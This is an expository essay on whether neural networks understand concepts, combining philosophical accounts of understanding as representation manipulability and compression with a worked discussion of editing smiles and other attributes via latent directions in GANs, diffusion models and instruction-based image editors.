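# Understanding as a matter of degree: do neural networks that manipulate internal representations understand concepts?

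## Defining understanding as a representation one can manipulate

Most philosophers think understanding is more than having the facts right. A pupil may know that the moon causes the tides and still not understand the tides, because she has no idea what would happen if the moon were heavier or further away. Philosophers usually start from the idea that understanding a thing means seeing how its parts relate to each other, but they disagree about what this seeing consists of.

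Under the manipulability definition, to understand something is to have a representation of it that one can manipulate in useful ways. A representation here is an internal state that carries information about something, that the system uses because it carries that information, and that can be wrong. For example, a woman relies on her mental map of her town to get around, though it may have a street in the wrong place. If the bridge is shut, she can rework the map in her head to find another way home. Her neighbour's map may cover fewer streets, or be no help once a road closes. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees, whereas an outright attribution is simply the claim that somebody understands.

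Artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's chatbots and image generators, contain internal states that carry information about faces, board games or bridges. Researchers can alter those states and watch the output change to match. This makes the networks look like candidates for understanding, but people disagree about whether they understand anything. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) distinguish three camps. Some people readily apply words like "understand" to language models, some allow only statistical or mathematical description, and some think the question doesn't matter as long as the outputs are good. Queloz and Beckmann think it does matter. They imagine a doctor who has asked a model about a puzzling patient and must decide whether to trust its diagnosis. A score of 95 per cent on a diagnostic benchmark would not be enough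 for her to decide, because she turned to the model for a case unlike the usual ones. She wants to know whether the model has grasped how the disease's causes, symptoms and treatments connect.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes two conflicting reactions to the models. It seems they couldn't do what they do without genuine understanding, yet it also seems they wouldn't fail as they do if they had any. A graded notion of understanding is appealing partly because both reactions can be sound, each about a different subject or a different degree of understanding.

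### Inside a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable quantities in it. Freeborn uses the example of a network that sorts pictures into cats and non-cats. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels goes in as a list of 784 numbers, and a probability that it shows a cat comes out. In between lie several layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another by the same recipe:

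y = σ(Wx + b)

Here x is the list of numbers from the previous layer, W is a grid of numbers that multiplies x, b is a list added to the result, and σ is a simple non-linear function, usually the one that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The entries of W and b in all the layers are the network's parameters. To train the network, researchers repeatedly run it on examples with known answers, measure its error, and adjust the parameters to reduce that error. They keep some examples for testing, because a network that does well only on pictures from its training may have stored them.

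Activations are the numbers that a layer outputs for a particular input. They change from picture to picture, while parameters stay fixed after training, so we should look for a representation of a particular picture in the activations. A list of 500 activations can also be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 500-dimensional space. A network's latent space is the space of such lists in which it encodes its inputs or from which it generates its outputs.

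A direction is a vector d in latent space along which one attribute changes. A researcher starts from a point z, computes z + αd for increasing values of α, passes each result through the rest of the network, and examines the outputs. Some image generators have a direction along which a face begins to smile. In networks trained on pictures of chairs, researchers have changed one latent coordinate at a time and found that one altered the chair's size, another the style of its legs, and another the angle of view. Often, a change meant to affect one attribute also affects others. Attributes that change together in this way are called entangled.

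One can use this vocabulary without claiming that networks understand. Freeborn grants that a network of the common type is literally a curve fitter. It divides the space of possible inputs into a great many regions and applies a linear formula in each, so its output forms a surface made of flat pieces. But as Queloz and Beckmann point out, this mathematical description applies equally well to models that give accurate diagnoses and models that give ludicrous ones, so it is not enough to determine which to trust.

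### The clauses of the definition

The manipulability definition comes from the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as representation manipulability* (2013), which builds on two observations. People who understand a thing can generally manipulate it, as people who understand engines can generally get engines to do things. But understanding is also mental, and a person can understand a glacier without being able to move it. Wilkenfeld accounts for both observations by requiring that a person who understands a thing be able to manipulate a mental representation of it, in a way that would let her manipulate the thing itself if nothing interfered.

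Spelled out, the definition gives the conditions under which a statement is true. Suppose somebody says, in some context, that a thinker T understands an object o, where an object may be an event, a state of affairs, a person or a work of art. The statement is true if and only if:

- T possesses a mental representation R of o;
- T could modify R in small ways to produce a second representation R′, where "could" covers the hypothetical situations that matter in the context;
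- R′ is still a representation of o;
- possessing R′ enables inferences about o, or manipulations of o, that are effective by the standards of the context.

Kelp (2015) criticizes the definition in *Understanding Phenomena*, but illustrates it well with Galileo's argument that heavy bodies fall no faster than light ones. If heavier things fell faster, a light mass tied to a heavy one would hold it back, and the pair would fall more slowly than the heavy mass alone. Yet the pair weighs more than the heavy mass alone, so it should also fall faster. Someone who follows this argument has a representation R of two tied masses falling. She modifies it slightly by regarding the two masses as one, and can then infer a contradiction. She has no theory of gravity. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that she understands why weight makes no difference without even having an explanation of it. Earlier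 manipulationists required an intelligible theory, but Wilkenfeld requires only a representation, in the thin sense of a computational structure that has content and can be mentally transformed.

The word "computational" in Wilkenfeld's definition seems to fit machines, but "mental" and "thinker" seem to fit them much less well. Anyone who reads the last two words strictly can dismiss neural networks without examining any, but that would be uninformative. To test a network against the definition, one has to drop "mental" and keep the other requirements, which extends the definition. The permissiveness objection, that the definition counts systems that plainly do not understand as understanding, is largely an objection to this extension.

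The context in these clauses determines both which hypothetical situations matter and what counts as effective. Søndergaard (2023), in *Understanding as Usability and Context-Sensitivity to Interests*, borrows Wilkenfeld's example of a student with a 4 on the AP calculus test, which American pupils take at the end of high school. She clearly understands calculus if she is being considered for a summer internship, but clearly does not if the post is a professorship in an elite mathematics department. If she is applying to that department as a student, the answer is unclear, though nothing about her has changed. Similarly, two people may agree about everything a language model can do but disagree over whether it "understands chemistry", because one has homework in mind and the other has drug design.

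### Where the degrees come from

The 2013 definition allows for degrees of understanding without mentioning them, because a thinker can satisfy most of its clauses more or less fully. One thinker's representation may survive more modifications than another's, or support a wider range of inferences. Søndergaard separates three things that vary: how easily the agent can work with the representation (manageability), how likely she is to succeed at a given type of task (reliability), and how many types of task she can do (scope). A person who can use a logical theory to spot tautologies, contradictions and invalid arguments understands logic better than a person who can only spot tautologies. Reliability has to cover situations that never arise, because a student who copies a neighbour's perfect answers gets everything right but would have got nothing right at another desk.

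Wilkenfeld's later paper, *Understanding as Compression* (2019), centres on what makes one person understand something better than another, and he draws his answer from his logic classes. Right after cramming for an exam, his students may be able to recite a 20- or 30-step derivation of De Morgan's laws (rules connecting "and", "or" and "not"). He could not recite it, but he can rebuild it when he needs it from a few basic facts, some rules and a sense of how such proofs go. He also describes a fellow graduate student who memorised an entire proof that a certain logical system is sound, so that he could write it out quickly in an exam. If that student had forgotten even a trivial step in the middle, he would have been lost, whereas a seasoned logician could have filled the gap.

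The comparative definition generalises from this. One person understands an object better than another, in a context, to the extent that she can generate more information of the kind useful in that context from an accurate and more minimal representation. Her understanding consists of a compact representation and a process for unpacking it. Wilkenfeld adds that she must have some idea of which information is relevant. A footnote also requires that the representation not produce too much that is false, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a person who stored one contradiction could generate every truth along with every falsehood.

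For a measure of compactness he borrows from statistics the principle of minimum description length. To store a body of data D one may first state a hypothesis H about its structure and then describe the data with the help of H. The best hypothesis makes the total length of the two as small as possible:

L(H) + L(D | H)

A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 take a million symbols to list, but anyone who notices the rule can describe them in a dozen words. Random digits cannot be shortened this way because they have no regularity to exploit.

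The compression account is a rival to the 2013 definition, although they share an author. The 2013 definition treats the ability to correct small mistakes in one's representation as part of understanding. Under the compression account, this ability is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, though a person with a good compact representation will usually have it. It seems sensible to keep both accounts when studying networks, because manipulability is the easiest to test, and compactness helps experimenters check whether that manipulability depends on anything better than storage.

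Wilkenfeld restricts his account to persons. He concedes that not every compression helps understanding. One could shorten a proof by exploiting a coincidental run of similar symbols, and nobody would understand the proof better for it. He replies that a computer might encode a proof that way but a person almost never would, and that we are interested in understanding as it exists in people. This makes the account hard to apply to networks, since they may well compress their data in ways no human could use. But his discussion of a painting softens the restriction. Storing the painting's colour patterns would be a poor way for most of us to understand it, but might be a good one for an artist studying why it provokes a visceral reaction. If machine-like compression can count when it serves a given purpose, then we need to settle which purpose a network's compression serves, and it is not obvious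 that only human purposes qualify.

Freeborn drops the restriction to persons. On his account, a system understands some property of a target when it contains an internal model that tracks a real pattern and supports reliable prediction. A pattern is real when some finite description of it compresses the data better than a list would and predicts materially better than chance. Understanding ranges from none, in a system that has only memorised its training data, to a great deal, in a system whose compact model captures how things in the target depend on each other over a wide range of conditions. Most systems fall in between, and a network's parameter count does not show where it falls. Freeborn recounts experiments from 2017 in which networks large enough to memorise completely random labels without error still generalised well when the labels were real.

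Kelp thinks most accounts of when somebody simply understands something go wrong by fixing a minimum first and adding degrees afterwards, which tends to set the minimum too high. He starts instead with maximal understanding, which he defines as knowing everything about a phenomenon, with all of that knowledge properly connected. A person's degree of understanding depends on how close they come to this. The connections matter as much as the amount of knowledge. Kelp imagines a man who has learned that a sample turned blue litmus paper red, that acids and only acids do this, that the sample was an acid, and that this is why the paper turned. Because the man heard each fact from a different informant in a different language and has not yet connected them, he understands very little of the event despite knowing a fair amount about it.

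An outright attribution of understanding is then true when the person is close enough to the ideal that they would very likely succeed at whatever task the context sets. One can write this as d(S, P) ≥ t(c), where d(S, P) is the degree to which S understands P and t(c) is the threshold for context c. Neither Kelp nor anyone else provides a way to calculate d, so the formula only shows what depends on what. Wilkenfeld also starts with degrees and derives outright attributions from them. The idea doesn't require Kelp's assumption that understanding is a kind of knowledge, which helps here because philosophers dispute whether networks have beliefs. Kelp asks whether the person would succeed if she had any further skills the task requires, so as to be fair to, say, a dyslexic student in a written exam. This proviso should not be extended to machines, with stored information in place of knowledge,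 because it would be far too generous. Even an encyclopaedia would do well at many tasks if it were granted the skills they require.

Kelp objects to the idea that understanding requires the ability to manipulate a representation. He argues that a being that knew everything but was completely passive, unable to draw an inference or rework a representation, would surely understand everything. Søndergaard replies that this may be true of an ideal knower but irrelevant to limited ones, who can store only so much and depend on being able to work out the rest. This reply seems good enough for neural networks, which are finite and face inputs not in their training data.

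### Whether the representation must be accurate

The comparative definition requires an accurate representation, though Wilkenfeld would drop the word "accurate" if given good reason. Examples like this one from the philosopher Stephen Grimm support keeping it. You find your refrigerator warm and dark, notice that it is unplugged, and think you understand why it stopped. In fact a short circuit broke it, and somebody unplugged it for fear of fire. You have misunderstood, and the obvious explanation is that your representation is false. But science uses many falsehoods, such as frictionless planes and perfectly rational agents, that seem to help people understand. Defenders of the accuracy requirement answer that when an idealisation helps, its false part is not what helps.

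Wilkenfeld (2017), in *Muddy understanding*, judges how good someone's understanding is on two separate dimensions, accuracy and ability. Søndergaard uses only ability. He argues that wherever accuracy improves understanding, it does so by making the agent more reliable or widening the range of things she can do. The owner of the dead refrigerator will push the plug back in, and it will stay dead. A driver who blames an empty tank when the battery is flat will buy petrol, and the car still won't start. These failures explain what is wrong with both people's understanding, without our having to value truth for its own sake. A less accurate representation is sometimes even better, because a limited agent can work with it. But Søndergaard insists that success must come from the content of the representation. If a scientist who believes in fairies muddles her instruments and stumbles on one discovery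 after another, he gives her fairy theory no credit for them.

I find a gap here that neither side quite covers.

 

Kelp describes a woman who invents a detailed story in which the Indian elephant descends from pygmy elephants living on the floor of the Indian Ocean. She can rework the story, correct small slips in it and draw inferences from it, but she understands nothing more about elephants than before. Kelp then supposes that the story happens to be true. It still seems to add nothing to her understanding, though it is now accurate and usable by anyone who relies on it. The story has no connection with elephants, because she would have told it whatever they had descended from. This is a reason to include "carries information" in the definition of representation, which is a stronger requirement than Wilkenfeld's. A network trained on data about its subject will usually meet this requirement.

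The dispute over accuracy matters less for networks than it may seem, because both sides agree that an error counts against understanding when it interferes with using the representation. They disagree about representations that are inaccurate but useful. Researchers can test a network on only a sample of its possible uses, so it is prudent to check its accuracy separately, even if Søndergaard is right about why accuracy matters.

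### What is inside, and what the system can do

These disputes reflect a more general choice between two families of accounts of understanding, described in *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues from philosophy, psychology and computer science. On model-based accounts, understanding consists in what a system has inside it, such as its representations or algorithms, while on ability-based accounts it consists in what the system can do.

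They illustrate the difference with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP retrieves its answers from a look-up table of real measurements of falling objects. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. Because the formula ignores air resistance, EQUATION gets only 76 per cent of the answers right on a hypothetical test, while LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent. A scientist who thinks that test performance constitutes understanding will say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. One who treats performance as indirect evidence of something inside the program will choose EQUATION, because it contains an explicit formula for how distance depends on time.

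Ability-based accounts do not necessarily favour the table. EQUATION can answer a question about a time that is not in the table, while LOOK-UP has nothing to retrieve. An ability-based account that gives weight to new cases therefore also ranks EQUATION higher. The 83 per cent score reflects the choice of test questions as much as the program.

Accounts based on internal models face the problem that someone can have a model without using it properly. If someone's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation but she regularly misapplied it, we would hesitate to say she understood it. Accounts based on performance face a different problem, since any finite set of right answers is compatible with many different abilities, and developers can tune a system to a popular test. Chen and colleagues class Wilkenfeld's compression account as a hybrid of the two families. His 2013 definition is also a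 hybrid, because R is something inside the thinker and the effective inferences are things she can do.

The review adds two optional requirements. The first concerns history. The model or ability may need to have come from the right sort of contact with its subject, which the elephant story lacked. The second concerns experience, and bears on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room argument that following rules for symbols is not enough for understanding. All four considerations come in degrees. A model is deeper if it contains more basic principles, as Newton's laws are deeper than Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which follow from them. An ability is greater if it extends to unfamiliar conditions or to questions about what would have happened if things had been different. A system trained on both pictures and descriptions of strawberries has more contact with strawberries than one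 trained on descriptions alone, and a person who has tasted them has richer experience. These scales need not agree, and there is no way to convert between them, so a claim that one system understands "more" than another is incomplete unless it specifies the scale.

In people, the scales tend to agree, so teachers can rely on short exams. A person who can explain how an engine works can usually also diagnose a fault in it. Queloz and Beckmann argue that inferring one ability from another is risky with language models, where many mechanisms of uneven quality run in parallel and contribute to each answer. A good answer may come from a sound procedure or from several crude ones that happen to agree, and a model may give a bad answer despite having a sound procedure because other mechanisms outweighed it. A claim about a network's understanding should therefore name the task and the range it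 covers.

Philosophers of science have tried to turn such criteria into things one can measure in a network, without claiming that networks have minds. Their proposal picks out three signs of understanding, which count as evidence for it and do not add up to a definition. The first is success that carries over, both to new examples of the same task and to related tasks. Error on test data measures the one, and the amount of retraining a network needs before it can do a new task measures the other. Another sign is that the network keeps the relevant information and discards the rest. If x is the input, y the right answer and h the activations of some layer, one wants a small value of

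H(y | h) + β · I(x; h)

where H(y | h) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once one knows h, I(x; h) is the amount of information h retains about the input, and β sets the balance between them. A cat detector that does well on this measure ignores the sofa. The last sign is good organisation. A driver who has memorised a separate list of directions for every pair of addresses is stuck when a road closes, whereas a driver with a map finds a way round. The nearest equivalent in a network is a latent space in which the attributes that matter are not entangled.

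On training data alone, the information measure can't distinguish a network that has learned a rule from a table that has memorized the answers. A table that stored only the correct label for each training picture would score perfectly, because it would leave no uncertainty about the label and keep no surplus information about the picture. The measure can therefore show that a network has discarded the right information. Showing that it did so by something like a rule also requires testing whether its performance carries over to new pictures, where the table would fail.

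The proposal uses the example of a gate that should open only for cats. A person, a heat sensor set to the warmth of a cat, or a neural network trained to recognise cats could control it. The sensor and the network may usually do equally well. But if a dog the size of a cat approaches, the sensor opens the gate, while the network may keep it shut because its later layers separate the features of cats from those of dogs. The network is therefore closer than the sensor to the person's understanding, and we can make this comparison without deciding whether the network has a mind.

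### Four questions for any case

Taken together, these definitions and disputes suggest four things to ask whenever somebody claims that a network understands a concept.

1. What does the network represent, and over what range? A state that tracks smiles in posed portraits of adults may carry no information about smiles in profile. Degrees of understanding depend on scope, and success inside the range of the training data says little about what lies beyond it.

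2. Who does the manipulating, the system or an outside investigator? In Wilkenfeld's definition the thinker modifies her own representation. When a researcher adds a vector to a network's activations, the network has a representation that somebody can manipulate, and it takes further evidence to show that the network makes such changes itself in the course of its work.

3. Is the result what the concept demands, with everything else left as it was? The modified representation must still be a representation of the same thing. If adding a smile also makes the person younger, the investigator has found a direction for some mixture of attributes, and the concept of a smile is at best part of it.

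4. Would a far simpler system pass the same test? LOOK-UP beats EQUATION if the questions stay within its table, and a heat sensor matches a neural network until the dog arrives. Where a table or a sensor would do as well, passing the test is no evidence of anything more than a table or a sensor has.

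## Adding a smile by moving along a direction in an image model

People who think neural networks understand concepts often point to programs that draw faces. Such a program draws each face from a list of numbers, and a researcher can make the face smile by adding a second, fixed list to the first. Adding the same fixed list works on other faces too, so the program seems to have a representation of smiling that people can usefully manipulate. Whether that amounts to understanding depends on what else changes along with the smile, and on whether the researcher or the program does the adding.

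### From a list of numbers to a face

A generator is a neural network that turns a short list of numbers into a picture. *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Radford, Metz and Chintala, 2015) describes one that takes 100 numbers and produces a picture of 64 by 64 coloured pixels, or 12,288 numbers. Its first layer spreads the 100 numbers over a coarse grid, and four more layers refine the grid until it is as large as the picture.

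The image model is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which two networks train against each other. The generator makes pictures from random lists of numbers. The discriminator is trained to distinguish those pictures from real photographs, and the generator is trained to make pictures that the discriminator classifies as real. The real photographs were about 350,000 faces cropped from images on the web, and they had no labels for smiling, age or anything else.

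The model's input is a list of numbers called the face's latent vector, z. No single entry controls smiling, so a researcher has to find a direction that does. The simplest method is to collect some faces that smile and some that don't, average the latent vectors in each group, and subtract the non-smiling average from the smiling one. Hair colour, background and other features that vary at random tend to cancel out, leaving the systematic difference between the groups.

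The other common method finds a direction by first fitting a boundary. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, generated 500,000 faces and used a classifier to score each one for smiling, age, gender, eyeglasses and pose. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and used most of them to fit a flat boundary between the two sets of latent vectors. The attribute's direction is the boundary's normal n, the vector at right angles to it. In one generator, the boundaries correctly sorted over 95 per cent of the high- and low-scoring faces not used for fitting, and over 75 per cent of all the other generated faces, which included ambiguous ones.

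Either way, the edit is the step along a direction described earlier:

z′ = z + αn

A negative α takes the smile away.

The two methods need not give the same direction. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025), which studies networks that recognise images, distinguishes the direction that reads a concept out of a network's activations from the direction that writes it in. A boundary's normal approximates the reading direction, and a difference of means estimates the writing direction. Suppose a photograph's brightness also affects the activation that best indicates a smile. A good detector will subtract brightness to correct for this, so its normal will have a brightness component even though brightness is no part of a smile. Shen and colleagues drew their latent vectors from a distribution that looks the same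 in every direction, so the two methods should nearly agree in their case, but deeper in a network, a direction that detects smiles well may be a poor one to add.

### A worked example in three dimensions

Suppose the latent space had only three coordinates, and the averages came out as follows:

- smiling faces: (1.2, 0.4, −0.3)
- neutral faces: (0.2, 0.1, −0.3)
- difference d: (1.0, 0.3, 0)

Suppose a new, unsmiling face is at z = (0.1, −0.2, 0.5). Adding d with α = 1 moves it to (1.1, 0.1, 0.5), and the generator draws the face smiling. The third coordinate doesn't change because it is the same in both averages.

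Now suppose that age lies along u = (0, 1, 0), so that the second coordinate records how old a face looks. The edit has raised it from −0.2 to 0.1, so the face smiles but has also aged. Perhaps the smiling people in the sample happened to be older. To get rid of the ageing, we subtract from d the part of it that lies along u:

d − (d · u)u = (1.0, 0.3, 0) − 0.3 × (0, 1, 0) = (1.0, 0, 0)

| | Latent vector | Age coordinate |
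|---|---|---|
| Original face | (0.1, −0.2, 0.5) | −0.2 |
| After adding d | (1.1, 0.1, 0.5) | 0.1 |
| After adding d with age projected out | (1.1, −0.2, 0.5) | −0.2 |

Real latent spaces have hundreds of dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same.

### Sums with faces and fonts

Radford and colleagues took the idea from earlier work on words, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", was closest to "queen". They tried similar sums with vectors for faces, and smiling woman minus neutral woman plus neutral man gave a smiling man. Sums on single examples were unstable, but averaging three examples of each kind made them work. The same arithmetic on pixels produced a noisy overlap, because one person's mouth isn't in the same place as another's. *GANspection* (2019) repeated the sum with a later generator and also got a smiling man.

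They also made a "turn" vector from four averaged samples of faces looking left and right. Adding portions of it to random faces reliably turned the heads. Later work used far more examples. In *Reconstructing Faces from fMRI Patterns using Deep Generative Neural Networks* (2018), the smile vector is the average of 1,000 smiling faces minus the average of 1,000 unsmiling ones. Subtracting it from a face made the face frown, although the labels recorded only whether a person was smiling.

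Fonts show more clearly what such a vector can contain. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, Carter and Nielsen (2017) used a generator trained on more than 50,000 fonts, which draws a 4,096-pixel character from 40 numbers. They subtracted the average latent vector of some ordinary fonts from that of some bold ones, then added the resulting bolding vector to the latent vectors of other fonts.

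When the generator makes a capital A bold, it lowers the bar and thickens the inside of the strokes more slowly than the outside, which preserves the enclosed space at the top. Simply thickening the outline would soon fill that space in. The generator also keeps the letters at roughly the same height. Professional designers do both, the first to keep the letter legible. The network learned both rules from the fonts, without anyone programming them in.

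Carter and Nielsen add that the principle about enclosed space is "merely implicit in the model". The generator follows the principle but can't state it, and the manipulability definition doesn't require it to. Their other doubts are more serious. Many of the generated fonts lack the tail on the capital Q, and strong bolding roughens the edges and wears away the serifs. They also see no reason why one vector should suit every font, because designers embolden serif and sans-serif letters differently. They expected better methods to replace such vectors within a few years.

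### Smiles that change something else

The same essay mentions a smile vector that made faces look more feminine as well as happier. More women than men were smiling in the training photographs, so the difference between smiling and unsmiling faces was partly a difference between women and men.

Shen and colleagues measured how closely this entanglement follows the data. In the celebrity photographs used to train one of their generators, age, gender and eyeglasses were correlated, because older men were more likely to wear glasses, while smiling was nearly independent of the rest. The generated faces showed almost the same correlations, and the angles between the directions reflected them too. The angles match because the correlation between two attributes in the generated faces equals the cosine of the angle between their directions, provided that the attributes vary linearly along those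 directions and the latent vectors come from a standard bell-shaped distribution. For the smile and age directions in the worked example, the cosine is 0.3/√1.09, or about 0.29.

The entangled generator represents its training photographs accurately but misrepresents smiling, because smiling doesn't make a woman more feminine or a man less masculine.

Projection removes much of the unwanted change in other attributes. Moving a face along the age direction also tended to make it male, and subtracting the gender component from that direction stopped this. Adding eyeglasses changed both age and gender until both were projected out. StyleGAN, a more advanced generator, first converts z into a second latent vector. The directions in this second space are already almost at right angles, so projection has little to remove, yet older faces still tended to acquire glasses. Attributes can therefore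 change together even when their directions are nearly perpendicular, and representing each attribute as a linear direction is an approximation.

Moving along a direction is also an approximation that holds only locally. With 512 coordinates, fewer than one random latent vector in a million lies more than five units from a given boundary. When Shen and colleagues pushed faces well beyond the usual range, the results stopped looking like the same person. They point out, fairly, that random sampling would hardly ever produce such vectors, but the loss of identity still limits how far anyone can manipulate the representation.

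A broad smile wrinkles the skin around the eyes, and wrinkles are also a sign of age, so a researcher who projects out everything an age classifier responds to may remove part of the smile. Better algebra won't solve this problem, because the researcher has to know which changes belong to smiling before requiring that an edit leave everything else as it was.

### Where a generator will put a door

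Moving z changes the whole picture at once. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) intervened on layers inside generators that make pictures of churches, bedrooms and conference rooms. A layer outputs a stack of small maps, which they call units, each with one activation for every location in the picture. They used a separate program to label the objects in each generated picture, then looked for units that were active in the same places as some object.

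One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables that varied in colour, shape and clutter. The match was loose, since the overlap between the unit's area and the tables was 34 per cent of their combined area. In a living-room generator, the first layer had almost no units that matched objects, the middle layers had many, and the late layers responded to materials, edges and colours.

A unit that is active wherever there is a tree might still have no part in drawing trees. To find out, Bau and colleagues switched sets of units off by setting them to zero, or on by setting them to a fixed high value, and measured the average causal effect:

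δ = E[s(x_on)] − E[s(x_off)]

Here s is the amount of the object in the picture, and E is an average over many pictures and locations. In conference rooms, switching off 20 of 512 units erased most of the people, and other sets of 20 did the same for curtains and windows. Tables and chairs shrank but rarely disappeared. In bedrooms, windows were just as hard to remove. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator has learned that a conference room must have chairs and a bedroom must have a window.

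Bau and colleagues tried adding doors to church scenes by setting the same 20 units to the same value at one place after another. On a building, this produced a door whose orientation, size, material and style matched the building. Doors appeared most readily where there was already a window or some brickwork. No door appeared in the sky or on a tree because something in the later layers suppressed it, though the researchers could not say how.

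Bau told MIT Technology Review, in *A neural network can learn to organize the world it sees* (2019), that "certain aspects of common sense" were emerging. A more modest description is that the later layers have learned which things appear together, since doors and sky hardly ever meet in photographs of churches. That is a good part of what a person knows about where doors go, but it includes nothing about what doors are for. The researchers also did only part of the manipulating. They supplied 20 constants, and the generator fitted the door to the wall.

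### From directions to instructions

Most later image generators work by diffusion. A diffusion model starts from random noise and, at each of many steps, predicts the noise and removes some of it until a picture is left. It has no short list z that determines the picture, since the starting noise is as large as the picture.

Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, found a substitute halfway through the network. The kind of network they studied squeezes the noisy picture into a compact set of activations and then expands it again. They call the space of these compact activations h-space. Adding a suitable vector Δh there, over a range of steps, changes an attribute of the finished picture. Leaving out some notation, an edited step is

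x_next = c · P(h + Δh) + D(h)

where P is the network's current estimate of the finished picture, D restores the noise that should remain at this stage, and c is a constant for the step. Only the estimate of the finished picture receives the change. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) later got very similar edits without this asymmetry, simply by adjusting the size of the change.

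Kwon and colleagues left the parameters of the trained models alone, and had trained none of them for editing, which is why the "already" in their paper's title matters. They report that h-space is homogeneous, meaning that a given change has the same effect on different pictures, and that it is consistent from one step to the next. This held for faces, dogs, churches, bedrooms and painted portraits.

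A text-to-image model converts a prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word, and generates an image from them. Researchers later began looking for directions among those vectors. *SAEdit* (2025) finds them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each vector as a combination of a few components from a very large set. A user can apply the chosen direction to a single word of the prompt and set its strength. *All-in-One Slider for Attribute Manipulation in Diffusion Models* (2025) does something similar for smiles, age and make-up in FLUX, a recent family of image models. Directions built from sparse components caused fewer unintended changes than adding the vector for the attribute's name, which suggests that that vector also encodes the word's associations.

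Many image models now also accept a photograph and an instruction such as "make her smile". *SliderEdit++* (2026) traces the development from early GAN directions, through sliders for single attributes, to current work on controlling the strength of any edit a user can describe. So Carter and Nielsen were half right, since people no longer need attribute vectors to make an edit but still use them to set its strength.

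Sliders have also been used to make training data. *VIBE* (2026) describes an image editor that follows written instructions. Its developers used sliders to make pairs of pictures meant to differ in one attribute, such as surprise or age, and attached an instruction to each pair. The sliders could also change other attributes, and this entanglement had already been a practical problem in 2017. The developers therefore discarded pairs in which the gender changed and, for every slider except age, pairs in which the apparent age shifted by more than three years.

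### How far an edit drifts

Shen and colleagues used a face-recognition network to measure how much an edit changes a person's identity. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the edited face looks less like the original.

| Attribute edited | Progressive GAN | StyleGAN, first latent space | StyleGAN, second latent space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Pose | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
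| Age | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Gender | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Some of this comes from the measure. Glasses and a turned head make face recognition less accurate even in real photographs, so part of each score reflects a good edit. Comparing scores across a row is more informative. For the age edit, the measured loss of identity is 0.47 in StyleGAN's first latent space and 0.28 in its second, though the same generator produces the pictures. How well a network can change someone's age while keeping them the same person thus depends on which of its internal representations one edits.

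Image editors that follow text instructions can also make changes the instructions didn't ask for. According to *Latent-Identity Tuning in Text-to-Image Personalization Models* (2026), FLUX Kontext often changes the identity of the person in a photograph, especially when the edit is as large as a beard, and edits can also alter the skin. In *ConserveEdit*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) show two examples in which Qwen-Image-Edit redraws the whole scene after a single instruction, then gradually zooms in and repaints it over repeated instructions.

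When the only precaution was to confine the edit to a region of the picture that a program chose automatically, the editor still altered a face or some text that it should have left alone on 48 per cent of turns. Jiang and colleagues reduced this to 2 per cent by generating candidate edits, testing each separately for progress, drift and quality, and copying everything outside the permitted region from the original. Their complete system made the requested change within the rules 53 per cent of the time. The remedy is sensible, but much of the restraint comes from tests and copying outside the editor, so the improvement is not evidence that the editor better understands what should stay the same.

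Failures like these are easier to describe in degrees than with a yes or no. If a generator can add a smile to a frontal portrait with little change to the person's identity, it has a usable representation of how smiles look in such portraits. If adding a beard makes the man look like a similar but different person, the representation of beards is still usable but less reliable. Neither result shows whether the network could tell a polite smile from a happy one, a distinction that is part of a person's concept of a smile.

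### Who moves the vector

One piece of evidence that the model understands smiling is that a vector computed from one set of faces also works on others, including faces that nobody had generated before. A look-up table of smiling portraits would have no entries for those new faces. Another is that a convincing edit raises the cheeks and narrows the eyes as well as changing the mouth, as happens when people smile.

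Shen and colleagues have some evidence that the edit does more than paste a smile onto the picture. StyleGAN feeds its latent vector into 18 layers. Changing the vector in every layer raised the smile score by 0.50, but changing it only in the last ten, which mainly control texture such as skin colour, raised it by 0.01. They also trained a separate network to turn "before" pictures directly into "after" pictures. It worked well for eyeglasses but less well for smiles, which require the lips to move. Still, face models built with simple statistics can also add a smile by vector addition, so these results do not show that the edit requires a deep network.

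The main objection is that the researcher does the manipulating, not the generator. The researcher collected the faces, scored them, averaged them, chose α and did the addition. The generator then drew whatever its input specified. A sculptor can also manipulate a clay head to useful effect without anyone concluding that the clay understands faces. The generator does contribute more than clay, because it adjusts the cheeks to match the mouth, which a sculptor would have to do by hand, but at best this makes the manipulation a joint effort.

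Models that take instructions partly meet the objection. When a user types "make her smile", nobody supplies a vector, and the network has to turn the words into a change in the picture. The user still decides what to change, but that doesn't seem to count against the network, since we give students credit for answering questions that examiners chose. It also doesn't matter much that some editing models learned from image pairs that developers made with sliders, because people learn from worked examples too.

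It is unclear whether an image editor modifies a representation of this particular woman or draws a new picture that fits both the photograph and the words. The redrawn scenes in the examples from Jiang and colleagues look more like new pictures. Editing that changed the smile but kept her identity through many rounds would be better evidence that the editor modifies a representation of her.

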